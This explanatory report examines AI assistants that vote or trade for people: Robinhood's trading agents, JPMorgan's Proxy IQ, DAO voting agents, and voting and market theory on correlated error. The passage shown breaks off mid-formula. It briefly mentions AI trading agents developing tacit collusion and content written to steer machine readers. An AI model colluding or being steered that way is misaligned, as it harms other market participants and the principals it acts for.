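# Delegating votes and market positions to personal AI assistants

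## What it means to hand a vote or a trade to an AI assistant

An AI delegate is an AI system that votes or trades for a person, or whose recommendation the person follows by default. Most AI delegates run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The person or institution the delegate acts for is its principal, and the company that builds, configures or sells it is the vendor. People have long delegated such decisions to shareholder proxies, fund managers and elected representatives. But a fund manager has a limited number of clients, whereas a few similar AI systems may soon advise or act for a large share of the voters in an election or the traders in a market.

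In the autumn of 2026, a bookkeeper at a community health clinic in California might ask an AI assistant for advice on two votes and a trade. The first vote is on Proposition 44, which the California Secretary of State lists as a requirement that such clinics spend 90% of their revenue on program services. The second is on the chief executive's pay, at the upcoming annual meeting of a supermarket chain in which she owns sixty shares. The trade would be selling her holding in an exchange-traded fund (a basket of shares that itself trades on the stock exchange) made up of American retailers. The assistant answers all three questions in much the same form, a recommendation with reasons, but the answers feed into institutions that work quite differently.

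### What an election, a company meeting and a market collect

An election mainly collects preferences. Whether the state ought to tell clinics how to spend their money is partly a matter of values, and a voter can hardly be mistaken about her own. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), a game-theoretic study, classifies such decisions as subjective because they have no ground truth, and distinguishes them from objective tasks, where one option is better. Proposition 44 also has an objective side. A 90% rule might move money to patients or it might close small clinics, and on that question a voter contributes a judgment rather than a preference. The bookkeeper has seen a clinic's accounts and most voters have not, but she can express what she knows only through a yes or no vote, which counts as much as anyone else's.

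Voting at a company meeting depends more on judgment. Most shareholders want the company to be worth more, but they disagree about whether this pay package will help. Some also care about wages or emissions and vote accordingly. Each share carries a vote, so the bookkeeper's sixty shares have almost no influence compared with a pension fund's millions. She can vote without attending by sending in a proxy vote, which someone else casts on her behalf.

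Trading brings private information into market prices. Suppose the bookkeeper has noticed that the shops in her town are emptying. If she sells the fund, her order lowers its price very slightly. If thousands of people in other towns have noticed the same thing and sell too, the price falls before any official figure shows the slump. Economists call this movement of a price towards what the asset is worth price discovery. Traders have influence in proportion to the money they stake, and they lose some of it if they are wrong, whereas the consequences of a mistaken vote are shared by everyone. Traders can also see the price throughout and react to one another within seconds, while voters learn the result only after it is too late to change their ballots.

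All three institutions do better when participants bring an independent signal, meaning information or judgment that others have not copied or drawn from the same source. The bookkeeper has one about clinics and one about shops. She has none about the chief executive's pay, which is probably where she has the most to gain from asking her assistant.

### Degrees of delegation

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea equipment. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. Their running example is a long research task that involves drafting plans and finding datasets. A vote or a trade is a much shorter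 task, so a slightly different scale fits it better.

| Degree | What the assistant does | What the principal still does |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Explains the measure, the pay package or the fund | Decides and acts |
| Recommendation | Names an option and gives reasons | Accepts or rejects it, then acts |
| Approval of a drafted action | Fills in the proxy form or the sell order | Confirms or cancels |
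| Standing instruction | Votes or trades, case after case, under an order given once | May change the order |
| Unsupervised action | Chooses the policy as well as carrying it out | Reads the log, may switch it off |

*Delegation Rights* (2026) highlights a jump in the middle of this scale, between a search engine that returns links and leaves the user to carry out each transaction, and an agent that works inside the user's own account with authority derived entirely from the user. The brokerage Robinhood and the bank JPMorgan already run systems involved in trading and proxy voting. In a public election, the voter still has to mark the ballot, so formally an assistant can only recommend a vote.

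The formal degree of delegation can mislead. A voter who copies an assistant's list onto fourteen propositions has delegated all fourteen decisions, whatever the procedure. Feng and colleagues raise the same worry about approval, since a disengaged user may approve actions without reviewing them, and nobody has a settled way to prevent this. More hopefully, they argue that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, so a vendor can make a very able agent ask before every action.

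People may not respond when an assistant asks them to check its work. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents debate policy questions for their users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and periodically joins new debates for which those notes seem sufficient, often without the user's knowledge. Users can edit everything the agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, 8 had ever revised one. People might check more carefully when their savings are at stake than they do for a debate on an experimental website, but over 90% of these users had never used the control meant to keep them in charge.

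### Mirrors and trustees

Someone who acts for another person has to choose between doing what that person says and doing what seems best for them. Political theorists call a representative who follows instructions a delegate and one who exercises judgment a trustee. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role to the voters of Bristol in 1774, telling them that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment" and betrays them if he gives it up to their opinion. Since "delegate" can also mean any AI that acts for someone, whichever way it behaves, "mirror" is a clearer word for a system that only reproduces its principal's stated wishes.

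In *guardian angel*, the essayist Gwern proposes a personal model that emulates one user's personality, values and preferences, so that the agent matches its principal as closely as possible. Even such a model can reflect only what the user chooses to reveal. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* treats that choice as strategic, because a group member who knows that a proxy will speak for her may gain by distorting what she tells it.

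Trustees have a different weakness. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had GPT-4o write biographies of a hundred imaginary Americans and then asked four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, to vote for them on policy questions. In the mirror condition the model simply predicted the person's vote. In one version of the trustee condition it scored how well off the person would be after a "yes" and after a "no", from 0 to 100, in each of six consecutive five-year periods. The researchers then added up each set of scores as

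U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅,

where α lies between 0 and 1, and cast the vote for the option with the higher total. With α near 1 the distant future counts almost as much as the present. They also asked each model for its own view, with no voter in the picture, to establish a default.

On contested questions, long-term trustee votes moved towards that default, with agreement rising from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The shift differed by party. Votes for Republican profiles matched the default 19% of the time under the mirror and nearly 62% under the trustee, while agreement for Democratic profiles fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. On questions where experts largely agree, the same drift looks like an improvement, with support for limits on carbon emissions rising from 75% to nearly 100%. But the default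 matched the expert view on every one of those questions, so the experiment cannot show whether the change came from better reasoning or a stronger pull towards the default. The experiment also had no real voters to check the mirror's predictions against, and the models are now old.

The right role may well depend on the decision. The bookkeeper wants money when she retires and probably has no preference of her own about selling or keeping a retail fund, so a trustee suits her. On Proposition 44, she may want the assistant to express her own view unchanged, including the parts an expert would dispute.

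### The case for delegating

The best argument for AI delegates is that they only have to do better than abstention or a guess made in the polling booth, not better than a well-informed citizen with a week to spare. *Affordability Is the Top Issue on California's November Ballot* (Baldassare and Klaus, 2026) counts fourteen state propositions for that election, in addition to the contests for office. Across the United States, Ballotpedia had counted 157 certified statewide measures for 2026 while several were still pending, compared with an average of 153 in even-numbered years from 2014 to 2024. The burden is hardly growing, but it was already more than most people have time for. Small shareholders also face many meetings each year, and most of them do not vote at all.

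In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an extract from their book *Rewiring Democracy*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders observe that elections carry very little information from citizens to lawmakers. They propose an AI proxy that would learn a citizen's politics from past votes and conversations, and ask only when the citizen's position on a new question was unclear. In its most modest form, the proxy would be a better voting guide, though one that could let a ballot include hundreds of questions. In a version they acknowledge is far more speculative, it would cast the vote itself, choosing from a menu of options rather than yes or no. In the most ambitious version, millions of proxies would act as a kind of legislature, debating and passing laws, and citizens would step in on the issues that mattered most to them.

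Schneier and Sanders raise the main objections themselves. A proxy may misread its owner or the ballot question, favour the views of the company that built it, or be hacked. To reduce misreading, they suggest that the proxy predict its owner's answer to a new question, check the prediction with the owner, and use its error rate to decide how often to ask. This depends on owners replying, and the Habermolt figures are not encouraging. The objection they treat as most basic, which has no technical remedy, is that people form political preferences by arguing with one another, so citizens who leave the arguing to machines may end up with few convictions for the machines to represent.

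Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has a narrower plan for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), where software can already cast votes. A DAO makes decisions through votes recorded on a blockchain, usually weighted by the tokens each member holds. In January 2026, Buterin called that design inefficient and open to capture, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026). In February, he posted a fuller proposal on X. He argued that DAOs face thousands of decisions that few members have the time or skill to make, and proposed that "we use personal LLMs to solve the attention problem" (Rodrigues, 2026, *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance*). Each member's model would learn from that member's past messages and stated values, vote on routine matters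 and flag the important ones. This would in effect return votes to members who now delegate them to a large token holder.

Much of the plan concerns secrecy. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, would let members show that they are entitled to vote without revealing their identity or choice, which makes bribery and coercion harder. Sealed computing environments would let the models read confidential material such as job applications. Agents would also bet on which proposals will pass, to filter out spam, and conversation tools would gather many participants' views before asking anyone to weigh in. Rodrigues notes that hidden votes also prevent small holders from copying big ones. But holders could still vote alike if their personal models all came from the same vendor.

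There is some evidence that delegation can help a group as well as its members. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes a model of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. In the model, artificial delegates that had learnt how absent residents vote took their places, and the outcomes matched those under full turnout. The review also reports experiments in which people bargained more fairly through an agent they had programmed, and in which groups facing a shared loss avoided it more often when they acted through agents. The budgeting result depends on each delegate reproducing how its own absentee would vote. If the delegates all filled gaps in their knowledge with the same assumptions, they would vote as a bloc.

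### Why good advice to one person can harm the group

That possibility is the first of four risks. Similar assistants may give thousands of people the same recommendation. When it is wrong, the result is a correlated error, in which many participants err in the same direction on the same case, so their mistakes do not cancel out. Second, independent information may disappear even when the recommendation is right, because people who follow it stop contributing what only they know. Third, agents that trade against one another may develop tacit collusion, which is coordination that harms others and is sustained without any agreement or message. Fourth, a vendor, or anyone who writes web pages or company filings with machine readers in mind, may influence many principals through the one system they share.

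Delegation can make a group's decisions worse even when the assistant is more accurate than each of its users. Suppose an assistant picks the better option seven times in ten, and each of a thousand voters, deciding alone, picks it six times in ten. Each voter does better by following the assistant. But if they all follow it, the majority is right only seven times in ten, whereas if they decided alone and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right almost every time. Users have no reason to take this into account, because each compares the assistant's accuracy with her own and sees no harm to herself from making the same mistakes as everyone else.

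The same problem arises with the retail fund. An assistant may be right to tell the bookkeeper that one shopper's impression of one town is a poor reason to sell. But if no shopper's impressions ever affect the price, the price becomes less accurate. When a question is purely a matter of preference, there is no correct answer to miss, and the danger is that the tally ends up measuring the models' leanings.

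Habermolt gives early evidence of that danger. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each debate were, on a scale where 1 means the closest possible match. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes, without consulting the user, averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written without consultation opened with the same words. Opinions from agents that users hosted elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, averaged 0.747, so a mix of vendors did not obviously help. Longer notes about the user did not obviously help either. The interview group contained only 33 opinions, and people who sit through an interview may already hold more distinctive views, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

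People may also delegate more than is good for the group. Under liquid democracy, voters can pass their votes to someone they trust, who may pass them on again. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) summarises the research on this system. Kahng and colleagues proved that no rule based on local information alone can guarantee both that delegation sometimes improves the result and that it never does real harm. Berinsky and colleagues found that both are likely to hold under more realistic assumptions. In two experiments by Campbell and colleagues, people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and both times the groups did worse than under plain majority voting, in which everyone votes. A capable AI agent could gather votes from far more people than any human expert in those experiments.

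## Operators' reports: AI systems that already vote or trade for people

Some AI agents already vote or trade for people, though nobody yet knows how much people will delegate to them. In 2026, the American brokerage Robinhood let AI agents trade in customers' accounts, and JPMorgan replaced its outside voting advisers with its own AI platform. A few DAOs began work on voting agents in 2025 but have achieved less. Almost everything known about these systems comes from the organisations that run them, which choose what to measure.

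### Robinhood

On 27 May 2026, Robinhood opened its trading platform to AI agents that customers had set up elsewhere. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a chatbot operate another company's software. It works with Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and several programming assistants, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. The customer pastes Robinhood's address into one of these assistants, logs in, opens a separate "agentic" account and moves money into it. She then tells the agent in ordinary English what to do. One sample instruction is to buy $100 of a stock every time its price falls by 2% or more in a day.

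The main limit on an agent is that it can trade only in a separate account, though it can read the balances, positions and order history of every account the customer has at Robinhood. At first it could only buy shares and sell the ones it held, so the customer could lose no more than she had put in. Finder, a consumer guide, reports that Robinhood has since added options and crypto. In its standard warning about options, Robinhood says that some complex strategies can lose more than the sum invested.

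In its launch announcement, Robinhood (2026) promised customers a notification for every trade and a button that disconnects the agent at any time. In the small print, it warned that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Both can be true, because disconnecting an agent blocks its next order but does not undo orders already filled. In this first version, customers could let their agents trade without asking them first. Robinhood said that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents and that it accepts no responsibility for losses.

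Connecting an agent this way takes some technical confidence. On 29 September, the company announced Robinhood Agents, which work inside its own app. The customer names the agent, funds its account and picks a model. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the choices were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The customer can cap how much the agent trades at a time. She also has to approve each trade unless she switches that setting off, although Finder describes trade approvals as still rolling out. Loops, which Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, lists as "coming soon", will let her turn a strategy into a standing instruction that the agent carries out around the clock.

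Roberts wrote that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access to the agents that week, but the company itself announced that they would be available "soon" to eligible customers in the United States. On the 27 October earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev described agentic trading inside the app as live but at an early stage.

Robinhood (2026) reports that its agentic accounts grew from zero in late May to more than 150,000 by 29 September. That is about one customer in two hundred. Tenev gave no new count on the October call, but said customers held over $250 million in these accounts, according to a Chinese transcript, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Robinhood's customers hold nearly $400 billion in total, so agentic accounts held about 0.06% of that. The average across 150,000 accounts is less than $1,700, and lower if more people have joined since September.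 Tenev said every agentic account starts empty, so customers must have moved this money on purpose. Still, most of them seem to be trying the agents out with small sums.

Robinhood also reported in its September announcement that agents "use Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day". A tool use is any request that an agent sends to Robinhood's system, so the number of trades could be a tiny fraction of 30 million, although Roberts's article described agents as "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, a help page from the period when agents could trade only shares, lists ten tools. Seven look up information such as a price or a balance, one simulates an order, one places an order and one cancels an order. Thirty million uses a day is about 200 per account, which an agent could reach without trading by checking a price every two minutes while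 the stock market is open.

Neither the two announcements nor the executives' prepared remarks on the October call included that number. They also left out how much the agents had gained or lost and how similar their positions were, which matters most for correlated trading. Tenev said that use and trading were both speeding up, but gave no figures for either.

The app version does give some reason to expect similar positions. Customers who connect their own agents can use any compatible model and any data, while those who use the app choose from a short list of models, one of which, GPT-6 Luna, is free until the end of the year. Every agent in the app starts with the same market data feeds, and extra feeds from eleven other companies mostly cost $5 to $10 a month. Many customers will probably stay with the free model and the standard data. They may still give it very different instructions,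 and a cautious saver should end up with a different portfolio from a day trader. But Robinhood also supplies sample instructions for people who don't know what to ask, and one is to build a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain". If a few thousand people give that instruction to the same model in the same week, they may well buy shares in many of the same small companies.

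Roberts suggests that agents might confer and move together into or out of an asset. Agents that shared a model, its data and a prompt could do so without conferring. For now, the sums are too small to matter in the shares of the largest American companies, which trade billions of dollars a day. They could matter in a little-known stock that trades a few hundred thousand dollars a day, which is the kind of stock the sample instruction targets.

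Roberts also reports Robinhood's legal position that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that a customer who acts on an agent's suggestion is in much the same position as one who asked the internet or a friend. That comparison may be fair for a single customer, but the risks to a market come from agents advising a hundred thousand people at once, which no friend does. eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents, and Roberts expects them to offer simpler ones soon.

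### JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

Proxy IQ acts for JPMorgan's asset-management arm, not for an individual. The firm holds shares on behalf of its clients and votes them at company meetings, using its own "reasonable judgment" of the clients' long-term interests, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Responsible stewardship for better client outcomes*. If the bookkeeper's retirement savings include a JPMorgan fund, Proxy IQ may help decide how that fund votes on a chief executive's pay, and she will probably have no say in it.

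Large investors have usually bought research and voting recommendations from a proxy adviser, most often ISS or Glass Lewis. In January 2026, news organisations obtained an internal memo saying that JPMorgan would stop using such firms for American companies and rely on Proxy IQ, a new AI platform. According to ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*, the system gathers and analyses the bank's own data on more than 3,000 annual meetings. None of the accounts of the memo names the underlying model. Private Banker International reports that the decision took effect immediately, whereas Particle.news' *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisers With In-House AI for U.S. Shareholder Votes*, an aggregator's summary, describes a transition in the first quarter and full use from 1 April, just before the busiest months for company meetings.

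A more important disagreement is over whether Proxy IQ votes or only advises. The law firm Paul, Weiss told its clients that JPMorgan would rely on AI tools to research companies and "make voting decisions". Private Banker International, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*'s reading of the memo, says that Proxy IQ manages the votes and produces recommendations for portfolio managers, and that the bank's stewardship team remains in place. Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, lawyers at another firm, understood the *Journal*'s report the same way in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*. The second version is more likely to be right, since it is more specific and closer to the memo. Paul, Weiss may only have meant that people will use the tools when they decide how to vote.

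J.P. Morgan Asset Management's undated policy on conflicts of interest also allows staff to vote against its prescribed guidelines. Portfolio managers or stewardship specialists make the case for an exception, an official called the proxy administrator reviews it, and a committee considers it if necessary. The policy calls for case-by-case decisions on some matters, including executive pay and shareholder proposals on environmental and social issues. A recommendation probably carries most weight on these matters, because the guidelines do not settle how to vote.

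Formally, people at JPMorgan decide each vote after Proxy IQ makes a recommendation. But an annual meeting usually has several items on its agenda, so 3,000 meetings require well over ten thousand decisions a year, most of them within a few months in spring. Portfolio managers with that workload may accept nearly all of the system's recommendations, which would make it an AI delegate in effect, but only the bank knows how often they disagree with it.

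Published figures for the assets involved range from about $4 trillion to more than $7 trillion, partly because they cover different things. Paul, Weiss put the asset-management business's assets under management at about $4 trillion. ESG Today gave over $4.5 trillion for the larger division that also includes wealth management. Private Banker International wrote of assets "exceeding $7tn" without stating the basis. That figure is probably what JPMorgan calls client assets, which also include money it holds for clients but doesn't manage. All of these figures are larger than the assets Proxy IQ covers, because it excludes bonds, cash, foreign shares, and American shares whose owners keep the vote.

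There appears to be no published analysis of how JPMorgan voted in the 2026 season. American funds must disclose their votes each year on Form N-PX, so someone could do one, but the filings don't record what a fund's software recommended. For comparison, *Review and report of ESG proxy voting at JPMORGANASSET MANAGEMENT*, a critique hosted on the website of the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network, draws on such filings and reports that the bank supported 15 of 65 climate resolutions in 2023, a further decline from earlier years. Because support was already falling, a lower share in 2026 would not show that Proxy IQ had changed anything. In December 2025, President Trump also ordered federal agencies to scrutinize proxy advisers more closely, accusing them of pursuing political agendas, and large investors have been rewriting their policies in that political climate.

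JPMorgan's move could reduce correlated error. According to Trump's order, ISS and Glass Lewis together hold more than 90% of the market for proxy advice, so a mistake by either one can affect many investors. A large investor that does its own analysis adds a separate judgment. Paul, Weiss expected customised voting policies to make results less predictable, which would be consistent with investors voting more independently. Braswell and colleagues expect more investors to build systems like Proxy IQ. If those systems all run on models from the same two or three laboratories, some of that independence may be superficial, though each investor's own data and guidelines would still make the systems differ.

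### Voting agents in DAOs

DAOs have a stronger motive to automate than most institutions because so few of their members vote. In *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, Shreves puts average turnout in most DAOs below 10–20%. Low turnout also makes them cheap to capture. If the holders of 15% of the tokens vote, anyone with about 7.65% of all tokens controls the result. An AI delegate that voted for many inactive holders would make such an attack more expensive, but the delegate could also reach 7.65% itself without anyone buying tokens.

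The organisation behind the NEAR blockchain has published the most detailed plan. NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* has three stages, each built around one product:

- A dashboard, due in the last quarter of 2025, would check each proposal for clarity, completeness and fit with NEAR's mission, and show the results to voters.
- A delegate agent, due in the first quarter of 2026, would cast votes on the basis of those same evaluations.
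- A manager agent, due in the second quarter, would add and remove members of committees. The foundation stressed that it would choose who makes decisions and would not make them itself.

The foundation planned to build a single delegate that others could copy and adapt, not a toolkit for making many. Versions that follow different criteria or learn one member's preferences would come later, as would functions that let members see the agent's reasoning and correct it. Until then, everyone who used the delegate would vote by the same evaluations. Those evaluations would also appear on the dashboard, so members who voted for themselves might follow them too. If the evaluation of a proposal was wrong, both groups could make the same mistake.

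NEAR's own posts confirm only the first stage. A member of the team announced an early version of the dashboard in the forum discussion under the roadmap. One commenter welcomed it but said it was too early to trust an agent with much voting power, and suggested limiting how much members could delegate to one. NEAR House of Stake, the body through which token holders govern the network, said in a later post that it was "actively developing" AI delegates, but did not say that any had voted. That post was about a research partnership with Stanford due to begin in earnest in January 2026. Shreves calls House of Stake "a credible live experiment", but does not report any votes by an AI delegate there.

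Event Horizon, one of the groups whose feedback went into NEAR's roadmap, got further than NEAR and had its agents vote in the DAO that governs Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. By Shreves's account, the DAO had lent Event Horizon voting power for a year and given it a grant to get more people to vote. The target was 2,625 participants, but about 10 to 15 voted on each proposal. After Event Horizon switched to autonomous agents, each proposal received 80 or 90 votes, all generated by AI.

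If one company configured all the agents, their ninety votes may contain little more independent judgment than one vote, and perhaps less than the dozen human votes they replaced, even though the change would look like a recovery on a chart of participation. Members objected instead that they had paid for human participation and had not authorised the change, and Shreves reports that a formal challenge followed. When the loan of voting power ran out around September 2025, the DAO did not renew it, which in Shreves's judgment effectively ended the initiative. Shreves does not say whether the company survived.

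At its peak, Event Horizon had more than 200 agents, which had processed over $204 million in votes. That figure presumably adds up the value of the tokens behind each vote, so the same tokens would count again in every ballot. It does not mean that agents spent or moved $204 million. These numbers also need caution because the only reference Shreves gives for Event Horizon's history is a May 2025 discussion on Arbitrum's forum, which began months before the voting power lapsed.

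The project's end is weak evidence of how well the agents voted. Shreves blames the unauthorised switch and lists other DAO services that closed in the same period mainly because they could not make money. They include x23.ai, which summarised proposals with AI, and Tally, which ran voting software for more than 500 blockchain projects.

### What the operators could publish

Robinhood's figures are probably accurate, since a listed company that misleads its investors risks being sued. They show that the system runs and roughly how large it is. The accounts of JPMorgan's memo show the same for Proxy IQ, in less detail. To learn whether a delegate changed a price or the result of a vote, someone would have to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the delegate, and the operators hold most of the records needed.

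Robinhood tells customers that, in a dispute, its staff can review what they asked an agent to do and what it actually did. It could use the same records to count how often agents running on the same model bought the same stock on the same day, and compare that with how often customers who trade for themselves did so. The first users were mostly what Robinhood calls "tech-savvy" and might have bought the same technology shares anyway, so the comparison would need to account for that. JPMorgan could publish each of Proxy IQ's recommendations beside the vote it cast, which would show how much the portfolio managers decide.

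DAOs are easier to study from outside because most of their votes are public. Anyone who knew which addresses belonged to Event Horizon's agents could subtract those agents' votes from each total and see whether any result would change.

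## Theory: what shared advice does to a vote and to a price

Subtracting the agents' votes from a total can show whether they changed a result, but judging whether the new result was better requires a theory of what a vote or a price is meant to achieve. For questions with a correct answer, the theory of voting goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who published it in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

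Condorcet considered a group that chooses by majority between two options, one of them correct. He assumed that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that voters' mistakes are independent, so one voter's mistake makes another's no more or less likely. Under those assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and a very large group is almost certain to be right. Each vote is like a toss of a coin slightly biased towards the truth, and over enough tosses the favoured side nearly always comes up more often.

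Suppose 101 voters are each right 60% of the time. If they decide independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Now suppose 21 of them follow one assistant that is right 70% of the time. When the assistant is right, the group needs only 30 correct votes from the other 80 people and almost always gets them. When it is wrong, those 80 people have to produce 51 correct votes, which happens about 29% of the time. Overall, the group is right about 79% of the time, although each of the 21 delegators is right more often than before.

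| Voters who follow the assistant | Group accuracy if each voter alone is right 60% of the time | Group accuracy if each voter alone is right 51% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 58% |
| 10 | 94% | 68% |
| 21 | 79% | 70% |
| 51 | 70% | 70% |

If 51 of 101 voters follow the same source, they decide a majority vote, and the other fifty cannot change the result. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) makes the general point that a group whose members follow one source reproduces that source's judgment, and adding voters adds little information.

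The advice would have to be much better to make up for this. For the group to stay at 98%, the assistant would have to be right about 97% of the time with 21 followers and 98% with 51.

The last column of the table supports delegating more strongly. People who know almost nothing about a question have little independent judgment to lose, so even a mediocre common adviser helps them. This argument is weaker for a large electorate, because the majority of a million voters who were each right 51% of the time would almost always be right if their mistakes were independent.

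In practice, votes are never fully independent. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that they still share evidence, concepts and circumstances. A misleading news report can push thousands of people who have never met towards the same mistake. The entry describes a more realistic theorem in which voters are usually competent but sometimes face misleading evidence. Larger groups still do better, but even an enormous group is right only about as often as its shared evidence points the right way. The 98% in the example is therefore too high for unaided voters, and the damage an assistant does depends on how much their mistakes already overlap.

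### How correlation shrinks a crowd

A short calculation shows how much overlap matters. Let N people each make a judgment with variance σ², and let every pair of judgments have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains N terms of size σ², one for each person, and N(N−1) terms of size ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] / N² = (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

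The first part shrinks as the group grows. The second part, ρσ², stays the same however many people join. The average of n independent judgments has variance σ²/n, and setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent judgments:

n = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ).

For a million voters and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 1,000,000 / 100,000.9, or almost exactly ten. Adding another million voters would barely change it, because it can never exceed 1/ρ.

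*Odds Law* (2026) derives the same cap but notes that the effective number describes only how tightly the share of correct votes clusters around its average. How often the majority is right also depends on where the correlation comes from.

In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) models correlation between votes that comes from copying. Each voter follows a common source with probability π and otherwise judges alone. If the source is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². A correlation of 0.1 therefore means that each voter copies the source about 32% of the time.

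In an electorate of a million such voters, each right 60% of the time, about 73% vote correctly when their source is right, but only about 41% do when it is wrong. The majority is therefore right only when the source is, which is 60% of the time, no better than a single voter. A majority of eleven independent voters with the same individual accuracy would be right about 75% of the time.

A large electorate can still reach the right answer despite a bad source, though, if few enough voters copy it. The correct votes of people judging alone must make up more than half of all votes, so (1−π) × 0.6 must be greater than 0.5. This holds when fewer than one voter in six follows the source, a limit that corresponds to a correlation of only 0.028. Karge gives a general version for any number of options. If voters favour the truth over each rival by an average margin of Δp, a large group is almost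 certain to be right whenever π is below Δp/(1+Δp). With 60% against 40%, the margin is 0.2 and the limit is again one in six.

This tipping point changes how the 101-voter example scales up. If 10% of a million voters followed the assistant, the majority would still almost always be right. If 21% did, the majority would be right only 70% of the time. The figure is 79% in the small group because the independent voters sometimes outvote a wrong assistant by chance. A vendor's share of voters could therefore grow for years without visibly harming such votes, until its assistant's advice started to decide them.

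Correlation does less damage when it comes from a shared tendency to find the same cases hard. In Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, each member of a committee has a hidden score made up of a part common to all and a part of its own, both drawn from a normal distribution. Each member votes according to which side of a cut-off its score falls. If each member is right with probability p and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, the majority of an endlessly large committee is wrong with probability

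Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters who are right 60% of the time and whose votes have a correlation of 0.1 (about 0.16 between the hidden scores), the majority ends up right about 74% of the time. This is close to what ten independent voters would achieve, and well above the 60% that copying produces at the same correlation.

If unaided voters are already this correlated, an assistant that was right 80% of the time would help them even if everyone followed it. Whether shared advice harms a group therefore depends on whether the assistant is more accurate than the group would be without it, not on how accurate any single voter is.

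Personalisation should help too, because personal assistants need not give everyone the same answer. Suppose everyone in a large electorate follows an assistant that is right 70% of the time. If the assistants all give the same answer, the majority is right 70% of the time. By Li and Hai's formula, the majority is right 77% of the time if the correlation between the hidden scores falls to 0.5, and 95% if it falls to 0.1. Competition between vendors has a similar effect. With five equally popular assistants whose errors were unrelated, the majority would be right about 84% of the time, though Li and Hai found substantial correlation even between models from different families.

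Only some kinds of personalisation bring new information. If a clinic's bookkeeper tells her assistant that she distrusts regulation, its advice on Proposition 44 will differ from her neighbour's, but she has told it nothing about whether the proposition would close small clinics. If she tells it what her clinic spends on rent, she adds an independent signal.

### From votes to prices

A market price is roughly an average of traders' judgments, weighted by the money behind each one, so the same formula applies. Suppose the bookkeeper's retail fund is worth $100 a share, and 10,000 traders with equal money at stake each estimate its value with a typical error of $10. The average estimate is typically off by 10 cents if their errors are independent, but by $3.16 if the errors have a correlation of 0.1. Adding more traders of the same kind would barely reduce the larger error.

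*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to traders' orders. It splits each order into two parts. The corrective part is proportional to the gap between the asset's value and its price, so it pushes the price towards the value. The other part reflects everything else that influenced the trader, such as a recent trend or a news story. These other influences cancel out if they are unrelated across traders, but if they are correlated, the variance of the average order has the same floor of ρσ². The price moves each round in proportion to the average order, so this variance carries over to the price.

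Correlated orders are harmful only when the shared information behind them is wrong. In a simulated market, adding AI traders moved the price closer to the asset's value when the traders had an accurate signal, and further from it when they all read the same misleading commentary. Crowds of voters behave the same way when they copy one source.

Markets have a defence that elections lack. A trader who notices that thousands of assistants have mispriced the fund can profit by betting against them, which moves the price back, while a voter who notices the same mistake on a ballot measure still has only one vote. The defence depends on someone having both the information and enough money to act on it, which is less likely for the little-known stocks in Robinhood's sample instruction than for a large retail fund.

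Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, add feedback to the picture. In their model, AI traders see an asset's value blurred partly by noise common to all of them and partly by noise of their own. Their predictions also affect the value they are trying to predict, for instance because vendors retrain the systems on prices that the systems' own trades have moved. The strength of the loop is

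r = φρβ/λ′,

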